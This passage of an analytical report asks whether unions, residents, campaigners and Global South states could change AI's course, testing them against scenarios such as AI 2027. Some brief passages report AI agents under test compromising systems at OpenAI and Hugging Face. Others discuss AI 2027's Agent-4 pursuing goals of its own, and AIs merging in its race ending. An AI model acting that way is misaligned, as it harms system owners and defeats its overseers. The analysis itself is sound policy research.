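| Gallium | China, 98% of output | Adds up to 11% to demand by 2030 |

The estimates for copper, rare earths and gallium come from the International Energy Agency, as cited by FP Analytics (2025). China's share of gallium comes from Bradshaw and Munro's *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction*. The platinum figure comes from the mining company Valterra, as reported in Botha's *SA is sitting on the hardware of the AI economy* (2026). Valterra calls the figure conservative and thinks demand could grow four- or fivefold within eight years. That would be a useful new market for South Africa, but the other buyers would still be much bigger.

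China controls the metals that AI depends on most. Its rare earth restrictions of April 2025 forced some carmakers to halt production temporarily. After China announced wider controls that October, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended US technology export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries, and China suspended the new controls in return. The bargaining argument is that minerals can win such concessions, but no country in the Global South has comparable control over a metal that AI needs.

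Copper looks more promising, because Latin America mines about 40 per cent of the world's supply and every data centre needs it. But AI companies can outbid nearly everybody else. By a common industry estimate, a one-gigawatt data centre contains about 27,000 tonnes of copper, worth $350 million at $13,000 a tonne. The whole data centre, including its chips, costs around $40 billion. Doubling the copper price would raise that total by less than 1 per cent, so builders and carmakers would run short long before AI companies did.

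According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), tripling the price of battery minerals would add only about 5 per cent to the price of electric vehicles and storage systems. Sellers could therefore charge more without losing many customers. But to obtain rules on AI, they would have to stop deliveries altogether, and buyers can prepare for that. The agency estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. It also expects recycling of the main energy minerals to rise from about 10 per cent today to nearly 20 per cent by 2040.

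Timing further limits what an embargo can do. It cannot affect chips that companies have already installed, so it would come too late in a takeoff that lasted only a few months. Over twenty years, buyers could open new mines and redesign their products. Mineral leverage would be strongest in between, after stockpiles ran out and before substitutes arrived.

### New Delhi and Geneva

Countries can also seek influence at international meetings. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in its series held in the Global South, after meetings in Britain, South Korea and France. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, credits the summit with showing how those countries' needs could come first. The South Centre wants two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue,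 to connect the summit's results with other negotiations.

| Forum | Place of poorer countries | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit | India hosted; over 80 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration | Voluntary commitments |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serve as individuals; one of two co-chairs must come from a developing country | The contents of its reports, which may not prescribe policy |
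| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Every member state may attend | No binding rules; the co-chairs summarise the discussion |

None of these forums can make an AI company test a model or hand over money. They can still matter, as the UN's climate panel did when its reports gave small island states evidence for treaty negotiations. But at New Delhi the head of the American delegation said his government rejected global governance of AI altogether, so there was no treaty negotiation for such evidence to inform.

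The campaign group Global Partners Digital (2026) came away from New Delhi uneasy. The programme covered nearly every AI topic, which allowed frank conversations but made it hard to build a broad coalition. The group also thought the Indian government was too close to the technology companies whose investment it wanted. This is a problem for Strategic Foresight Group's plan, because a government trying to attract data centres is unlikely to threaten to exclude their owners from its market.

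Poorer countries also want different things from one another. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how the concentration of infrastructure, capital and models deepens divisions within the Global South. India can hope to attract data centres and build its own models, while a Pacific island state has no large market or mineral supply to bargain with. Strategic Foresight Group acknowledges that countries judge extreme risks differently depending on how developed their own AI industries are.

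Poorer countries have acted together at least once. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and poorer countries supplied most of the majority. The United States voted against the appointments and could not block them, but the vote decided only who would write the panel's reports.

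## What workers, residents and campaigners have done about AI

Outside the UN, strikes, ballots and threats to resign have rewritten contracts, stopped building projects and put a chief executive back in his job.

Some of these actions could affect the development of AI (building more capable models and the chips and data centres they need). More of them affected only its use (who applies AI to what, and on what terms).

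### Hollywood and the docks

About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days from 2 May 2023. Without their scripts, late-night shows went off the air at once and much other production halted later. The writers' main demands were about pay and staffing, but their union, the Writers Guild of America, had also asked for limits on AI. The studios had at first offered only an annual meeting to discuss technology.

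Under the contract that ended the strike:

- Nothing an AI produces counts as "literary material", so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio can't make a writer use AI, though a writer may use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material has to say so.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that studios may not train AI on its members' scripts.

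The first of these terms matters most. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio might have generated a bad draft with a chatbot and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Under the contract, that writer gets the rate for a first draft, so the studio saves nothing by calling the job a rewrite.

The last term left the dispute over training unresolved. Book authors later took a similar argument to court, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The payment was for downloading pirated copies. Training on books continued, since the judge had already ruled that it was lawful in itself.

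Screen actors struck for 118 days in 2023 and won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Video game performers went on strike for similar protections in July 2024 and stayed out for most of a year. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the American east and Gulf coasts for three days. Their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals, though the dispute was more about cranes than AI.

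All these unions constrained employers who wanted to use AI, but none of them slowed its development. The companies that build the models weren't parties to the contracts. A writers' strike can withhold only future scripts, and AI companies had already trained on decades of old ones.

### Strikes at the memory chip makers

Samsung's workers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors. AI companies can't do without it, and Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung had already sold its entire 2026 output of the newest kind. Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean company, together make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips.

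The dispute was about bonuses. Samsung capped them at half of a worker's annual salary, while SK Hynix had removed its cap and paid far more. The union wanted Samsung to remove the cap and set aside 15 per cent of operating profit for staff.

More than 40,000 Samsung workers went on strike in April 2026, according to SamMobile (2026). The union claimed that during one night shift output fell by 58 per cent in the foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, and by 18 per cent in memory. Kundu reports in *A Samsung factory strike may push DRAM and NAND prices even higher* that most of the lost memory output was for consumer products.

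Hours before that night shift, the union had announced it would go ahead with a longer strike of 18 days, starting on 21 May. South Korea's prime minister warned that the strike could cost the economy up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion), and officials threatened to use emergency powers, which can suspend a strike for 30 days. The union called off the walkout after last-minute talks with a government mediator, according to AP's *Samsung's Union Puts off Strike After Reaching Wage Deal with Company*.

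Samsung agreed to abolish the cap and set aside 10.5 per cent of operating profit for bonuses, according to Engadget's *Samsung union suspends strike after reaching tentative deal on bonuses*. At the record profit rate of early 2026, that would be about 24 trillion won ($16 billion) a year, though the payments depend on profit targets. The Korean news agency Newspim reported that over 70 per cent of those voting approved the deal.

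The strike threat therefore moved a lot of money without slowing AI. A full strike might have slowed it a little. Kundu cites estimates that it would have cut the world's supply of DRAM, the main kind of working memory, by 3 to 4 per cent, and that production would have needed another two to three weeks to recover. AP expected higher prices and delays to investment in AI infrastructure. But Samsung was already shifting production towards HBM in case of a strike, according to the market research firm TrendForce, so phone and laptop makers would probably have run short before AI companies.

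The settlement also gives Samsung's workers a reason to want the AI boom to continue, since their bonuses now rise with the profits from it. This makes their union an unlikely ally for anyone who wants AI to slow down. The union's power may not last. Fan (2026) reports in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* that it lost its status as Samsung's majority union within about a week of the vote, after its membership fell sharply.

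Workers outside the chip industry can also delay chip production. In June 2026, drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete in South Korea went on strike, reportedly stalling work on new Samsung and SK Hynix plants, according to Lillian Chen's *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (2026). Such a strike does not affect the current supply of memory but can postpone the supply from a new plant. Bonuses have led to a dispute in Taiwan too, where workers at the American memory maker Micron planned to strike over their share of the profits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's Taiwan union will launch a one-day strike this week*.

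### Data workers

Data workers also do work that AI companies need, but the companies have found them much easier to replace. They draw boxes around pedestrians in videos for driverless cars, rank chatbots' answers and write better ones. Some read descriptions of child abuse and murder to train filters to recognise such material. Content moderators do similar work for social networks, often employed by the same outsourcing firms.

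For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied 210 sets of instructions given to data workers and interviewed workers, managers and clients, mainly in Latin America. They found that clients set the categories in advance and workers have little room to question them. A worker in Caracas who thinks a label makes no sense has to apply it anyway or risk losing the pay for the task.

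Data workers' pay is low even in rich countries. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Kotaro Hara and colleagues, 2018) covered 3.8 million tasks logged by 2,676 people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Median earnings were about $2 an hour, partly because workers spent so much unpaid time looking for tasks. A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the campaign group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

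*Time* magazine reported in 2023 that staff in Kenya employed by the outsourcing firm Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. An extra $2 an hour for each worker would have doubled the best-paid workers' wages and added 16 per cent to OpenAI's bill.

Kenyan workers have organised more visibly than most:

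1. Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator, in 2019 after he led colleagues in demanding better pay and conditions. He sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022.
2. Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content, and about 260 moderators faced losing their jobs. Meta gave the work to another firm, Majorel. Over 180 moderators sued, claiming among other things that Majorel had refused to hire people who had worked for Sama.
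3. On 1 May 2023 more than 150 workers who had moderated or labelled material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union.
4. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued there. Doctors later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators.
5. Kenyan data labellers founded their own association in January 2025.

The ruling on Meta was an important victory, because companies use outsourcing partly to shield themselves from such claims. Meanwhile, the work moved elsewhere, and by 2025 a contractor was moderating Meta's content in Ghana, where moderators soon described similar conditions. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, had abruptly left Kenya in March 2024.

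It is hard to prove that organising drove the work away, because Sama blamed the economic climate and outsourcing firms move for many reasons. But any data worker in Nairobi can see that the work left after workers organised, and so can the Kenyan government, which wants outsourcing jobs. President William Ruto has promised the industry legal changes to protect it from such lawsuits.

AI companies have also found ways to use fewer of these workers. In 2022 Anthropic published a method in which a model, rather than people, judges which answers are harmful, using written principles. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers on most of the tasks tested, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

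Demand has shifted towards experts. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers and announced a tenfold increase in specialist tutors. Companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers many times the Kenyan rate to write hard problems and mark models' answers. These people are harder to replace, like the skilled workers whose recordings train Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. However, they rarely meet one another, and they have less need to organise because most could go back to their own professions.

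Data workers changed the law on who can be sued, and a few changed how employers behaved, but they did not slow AI development. In 2022 Sama ended its OpenAI contracts eight months early, and ChatGPT still came out that November.

### Staff at AI companies

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract expire the next year, but it had little effect on military use of AI because the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

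OpenAI's staff won a faster and more complete victory in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back by the following Wednesday, and most of the directors who had removed him had left.

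This threat was unusually strong for two reasons. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered jobs to everyone who left, so the staff risked little by resigning. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the company collapsed. OpenAI was worth nothing to the board without its staff. The employees count as a constraint on the four grades because they reversed a decision that belonged to the board.

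Development didn't slow, and the revolt may have helped it continue by weakening a board that had the power to stop it. The employee protest in *AI 2027* similarly saves the job of a chief executive who wants to continue.

Other staff have tried to slow AI development. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, asked for a right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Journalists had already revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise it, and the company had then promised not to enforce those agreements. The promise made leaks and warnings easier but did not affect training.

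The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" had over 1,100 signatories at launch, more than the number of OpenAI staff whose threat to resign got Altman reinstated in 2023. The letter was much weaker, however, because it carried no such threat and could only persuade. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of a break-in the same month, when AI agents under test compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If companies became more cautious afterwards, the break-in had given them a stronger reason than any petition could.

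In September 2026, marchers in San Francisco called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to leave their jobs, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

### Residents and data centres

Residents have come closest to slowing AI development itself. Companies train and run models in large data centres, which need land, power and usually a permit. People who live nearby can block the permit or vote out the officials who grant it. Most opponents object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use, and some also object to AI.

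| Period | Projects blocked or delayed in the United States | Value |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and the second from the same tracker, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). 10a Labs, an AI research company, maintains the tracker, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. It sells detailed reports on the political risks of data centre projects, so it has a commercial reason to make those risks look large. Its count may still be right, but anyone who wants to check it has to pay for the project-level data.

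The totals also combine cancelled and delayed projects, so a $10 billion campus that opens three months late adds as much as one that is never built. And each project's value may cover several years of construction. For both reasons, the $198 billion for the half-year does not mean that residents stopped a quarter of the $745 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the biggest builders' expected investment in 2026.

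Independent estimates suggest that much of the planned data centre capacity will open late. The research firm Sightline Climate expected delays at 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 American data centres due to open in 2026, as Hiar (2026) reports in *Data center construction delays grow*. It blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, according to the Swedish report *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* by Dagens PS. Even so, the bank forecasts that American data centres will draw 66 gigawatts in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2025.

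Opposition can raise costs before anybody refuses a permit. Dagens PS reports that American banks now check a project's local support before lending to it, because they don't want to spend months on one that residents will stop. Some local governments have acted before a developer arrived. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. New York's governor has launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind.

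In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres and ordered an audit of projects. The main cause was pressure on the electricity grid rather than opposition from residents. By late 2025, developers had asked the state's grid operator to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand, over twice the most that Texas had ever used at once. Many of those projects were speculative, and planners could not tell which ones would be built.

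Politics may have affected the timing. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. She beat him in November. Data Center Watch had found limited evidence in September that data centres consistently decide elections, so it would be too much to credit them with her win.

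Votes on data centres themselves are easier to interpret. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Other counts differ slightly. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites 44 restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the companies and their allies gained very little from their spending.

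These measures are narrower than the results suggest. Many apply only to projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap does rule out AI campuses on the scale of Meta's site in Louisiana, where the company has contracted for 7,000 megawatts. But state law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review notes that limits on new building make existing data centres more valuable. Companies that built first may therefore benefit from the opposition to data centres.

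Residents are more likely than workers or campaigners to have delayed AI development, though nobody has measured by how much. A company refused permission to build a data center in Ohio can try Louisiana or the Gulf states. It can also give its most important training run priority on the chips it already has, in which case customers would notice the shortage before researchers did.

### Street protests

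In the *AI 2027* scenario, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington in late 2026. PauseAI (2026), which organised the London march of 28 February 2026, called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI and put the crowd at more than 300. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gives an organisers' figure of up to 500.

| Protest | Size |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s fictional march, Washington, late 2026 | 10,000 |
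| London, February 2026, for a pause in AI development | 300 to 500 |
| Virginia's state capital, early 2026, against data centres | 200 |
| San Francisco, September 2026, for a pause and a treaty | Dozens |
| One weekend in July 2026, against data centres | 142 protests in 42 states |

PauseAI's British branch led another London march later in the year, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* also reported hundreds of marchers. The scenario's figure for a single march was therefore at least 20 times too high, unless a later march was far bigger. A coalition called a national walkout to "freeze AI" for 20 October, with partners including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Women's March, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. But the organisers planned it for many sites, so even a large turnout would not have formed a single crowd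 in Washington.

The data centre protests in July may well have matched the scenario's fictional number when combined, since an average of 70 people at each of the 142 protests would come to almost 10,000. Strikes have been bigger, with over 40,000 people joining the April stoppage at Samsung. The scenario was roughly right about how many people would turn out, but most did so over pay or electricity rather than AI's dangers.

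The London marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, but they had nothing to withhold from companies that refused. Public anger seems to have more effect on how companies sell their models. In March 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI was trying to add safeguards to its Pentagon contract after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. The safeguards would change how the armed forces may use OpenAI's models, but not how quickly the company develops new ones.

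### Campaigns behind state laws

Campaigners who can't persuade a company to change have often turned to state legislators, who need their votes. They first had to protect the states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Teamsters and other unions opposed it, as did children's charities, AI safety groups and many state officials. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

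New AI laws took effect in Illinois and California on 1 January 2026. Three Illinois laws restrict how AI is used. One requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and bans them from using it in ways that discriminate. Another requires community colleges to have a qualified person teach each course. The third has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025, and the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported it. Social workers had a professional interest in the ban, but they could also explain to legislators what a chatbot might do to a suicidal patient.

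The California Labor Federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling it too broad.

Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. Its sponsors were campaign groups, including Encode, which began as a student organisation. They had learned from the defeat of a stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have made developers liable for some disasters and required them to be able to shut their models down. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had supported it.

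SB 53 requires less of large developers. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't restrict what they train, so it affects development only if disclosure embarrasses a company into changing its plans. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. That protection would have covered some of the people at OpenBrain who found out what Agent-4 was doing.

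## Whether adding these actors would change the events

Unions, residents and small states have changed real decisions about AI, but in the best-known AGI scenarios they seldom change anything.

| Scenario | Workers | Civil society and the public | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Affected population; OpenBrain's staff are briefly a constraint | Constraint in October 2027, and for longer in the slowdown ending | Affected population |
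| Altman's 2024 essay | Affected population | Absent | Absent by name |
| Amodei's 2024 essay | Affected population | Charities help the deciders | Mostly an affected population |
| Citrini Research's memo | Affected population | Protesters are an affected population; unions are absent | India is an affected population; most others are absent |
| Plan A | Affected population | Voters are a constraint, then decide on the dividend; unions and campaigners are absent | Affected population |
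| British government's five scenarios | Affected population | Constraint in two, affected population in three | Absent |
| Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios | Affected population | One research collective is a decider; campaigners are an affected population | Barely present |

Neither workers as a group nor poorer countries decide anything in these scenarios. The public's role varies more, probably because voters can influence decision-makers through the state, while striking workers and ministers in poorer countries have to pressure companies directly. In the British scenarios, the public is a constraint only in the two where AI is least capable.

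These actors have little effect on events, for different reasons in each scenario. In AI 2027, outsiders are too slow and know too little. In the Citrini memo they have time, but the protesters' blockade changes nothing and Congress passes no bill. Amodei assumes that most people in poor countries will agree to what he proposes. The British civil servants left out government action on purpose, so the protesters in their scenarios have nobody to persuade.

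### Three conditions

Adding a union to a scenario enlarges its cast. It changes the dynamics only if the union meets three conditions:

1. It controls something that a decider needs.
2. It can act in time.
3. The decider cannot bypass it.

American air traffic controllers met the first two conditions when about 13,000 of them went on strike in August 1981. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000, and supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept a reduced number of planes flying. OpenAI's staff met all three conditions in November 2023, because the board could not replace 700 people over a weekend.

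An actor that meets the conditions may still choose to do nothing, or may speed events up. The conditions also leave out persuasion, since a decider can change her mind after hearing a good argument.

### OpenBrain's two-month lead

In AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. If a strike or a court order stopped only OpenBrain, and DeepCent could repeat OpenBrain's progress at the same speed, DeepCent would take the lead after two months.

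But in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. DeepCent would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two, so the stoppage would have to last longer than about four months.

OpenBrain's researchers could not achieve this by walking out. A complete walkout in June 2027 would halve the speed of OpenBrain's research, bringing it down to roughly DeepCent's. OpenBrain's lead would stop growing but would not disappear.

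Technicians who can switch off a data centre, or the grid workers who supply it, could stop OpenBrain completely. The White House could respond under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. In the story, the government also has a plan to take the trailing American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

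Even putting DeepCent ahead might not change the ending. In the race ending, both countries' AIs have goals of their own and eventually merge, so the delay might only affect which of them had the stronger position.

A delay that affected both companies equally would make events happen later but in the same order. Little else would change unless somebody used the extra time, for example to work out what Agent-4 was doing, or the delay pushed the story past an event with a fixed date. With a 13-month delay, the Oversight Committee's October 2027 vote would take place in November 2028, the month of a presidential election.

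Outsiders have a better chance of changing that vote than of changing the race. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so two changed votes would reverse the result. Suppose public anger gave each of the six a 10 per cent chance of switching, independently of the others, while the other four held firm. The chance that at least two would switch is 11 per cent. If each had a 30 per cent chance, it would be 58 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real committee members influence one another. Pressure of this kind does, however, help bring about the slowdown ending.

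| Group in AI 2027 | Has something a decider needs | Can act in time | Hard to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who record tasks to train Agent-2 | Yes, in January 2027 | Only if they are already organised | No; OpenBrain also trains on its models' output |
| OpenBrain's researchers | Yes, but less each month | Yes | Less each month |
| Power and data centre workers | Yes | Yes | For a while, until a court or the army steps in |
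| American public | Yes: votes and approval | Only just, after the October leak | Yes, until AI starts to shape public opinion |
| Countries that buy AI | Little; OpenBrain keeps its best models for itself | Yes | No |
| Countries that export metals | Sometimes | No; OpenBrain already has its chips | For a few years |

On this reading, the public and the power workers are the most likely to change the events, but AI 2027 gives a role only to the public.

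### Nine months or 45

OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. The table compares those nine months with how long some real actions took.

| Action | Time it took | Fits into 9 months | Fits into 45 months |
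|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff's revolt, 2023 | 5 days | Yes | Yes |
| American writers' strike, 2023 | 148 days | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to signature | Almost 9 months | Barely | Yes |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the identical drafts to signature | Just over 10 months | No | Yes |
| Waiting for the next presidential election | 20 months from March 2027 | No | Yes |

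The nine-month column assumes that people start in March, when hardly anyone outside OpenBrain knows what it has built, so most people would have less time. The company announces AGI in July. If a strike as long as the writers' began with that announcement, it would end at about the time superintelligence arrived. People who first heard about Agent-4 from the newspapers in October would have two months before superintelligence.

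Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a pace up to about five times slower or faster plausible, but that range is for 2027 as a whole, not these nine months in particular. If it also applies to the nine months, the slowest version takes 45 months and superintelligence arrives in December 2030. Americans would elect a president in November 2028 and a new Congress in November 2030, and there would be time for every action in the table. In the fastest version, the nine months shrink to less than eight weeks, which leaves time for little more than a revolt like the one at OpenAI.

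The speed that AI 2027 assumes is therefore much of the reason it excludes people. Somebody who thinks unions belong in the story has to argue that AI research will go more slowly, and the absence of unions from the scenario is not evidence for that.

### When employers and states stop needing people

A slow takeoff would not guarantee these groups any influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. If this is right, a writer who gives workers no influence may be predicting that they will have none, rather than overlooking them. This is a better defence of the narrow cast than saying that events move too fast for other groups to matter, because it would still apply if the events took 30 years.

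Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies and governments serve people. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, is that companies and states cannot function without people. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals around 70 per cent of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

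Cheaper and better AI would remove these needs one after another:

1. Companies replace staff, because those that refuse lose business to those that don't. Unions lose leverage, since employers have somebody else to do the work.
2. People earn less, so what they want to buy has less effect on what companies produce.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. They have less reason to educate people or to keep them happy.
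4. Automated police and armies don't refuse orders, and better surveillance lets a government break up a protest before it starts.
5. Companies that have grown rich from AI spend money on politics and the media to protect their position.

People might live well for much of this time. In the milder version, they have investments or government payments and lose only their say in what happens. In the worse version, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

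*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need educated, productive citizens to tax, and many such governments neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to do the same. They think poor countries would do especially badly, because rich states would find it hard to extend a basic income to people who aren't their citizens.

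But oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries earned about the same per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt pushes rulers like Oman's to spend on their people.

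Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every serious threat. They add that a ruler can always take back concessions. They find Norway more encouraging. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, so what people win before AI replaces them could matter long afterwards.

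So it matters when they lose their leverage, and they would not all lose it at once. Office workers would probably lose theirs first. Drago and Laine expect manual work to keep some value until robots improve, so an electrician might still be able to bargain several years after a programmer could not. Soldiers would keep their leverage until governments automated the army. Elections might continue, though Kulveit and colleagues warn that votes would count for less once politicians relied on AI to write and interpret laws.

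Workers can also lose leverage before AI is good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes that outcome more likely.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. If the share that other governments get from taxing AI and the companies that use it rises towards those levels, they will depend less on their residents.

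This suggests that workers should bargain early. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to base safety measures on what AI can do, but say that workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear. Waiting is reasonable if people who have lost their jobs can still influence the government. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, those people will have less influence by the time their job losses appear in the statistics.

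### Resistance and its limits

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people also notice what is happening to them and organise, and that a gradual loss of power gives them years to do so. Workers displaced by AI are also often highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier generations did. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause a social upheaval before anybody builds it, and calls this a "social singularity".

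He admits that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. His historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. The English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success, even though the government transported almost 500 of them to penal colonies. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was so cheap that a threshing machine saved a farmer little, so some broken machinery was enough to deter him. The White House in AI 2027 believes it is competing for control of the future and would tolerate much more disruption than those farmers did.

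Jedlička also expects some workers to defend AI. People whose jobs depend on AI companies could join the companies' owners in an "AI-loyalist" bloc against AI's opponents. Samsung's workers, whose bonuses are tied to profits, would be natural members. Adding these actors to a scenario could therefore speed up its events as well as slow them down.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it and companies to use their wealth to prevent it. They disagree with Jedlička largely about whether people will organise before that happens, and neither side gives dates.

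### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the assumption that people will run out of useful work. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything without taking control from anyone. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that people's jobs will increasingly consist of working with AI and controlling it. Those workers would keep some leverage because they could refuse to supervise the AI.

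Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. If AI takes as long, unions will negotiate over it many times and courts will rule on it, so a scenario that leaves them out will get the events wrong.

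Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, so they see no need to describe a world further ahead. A LessWrong forum reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), attributes their essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which the reply's writer admits to as well. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence against the essay.

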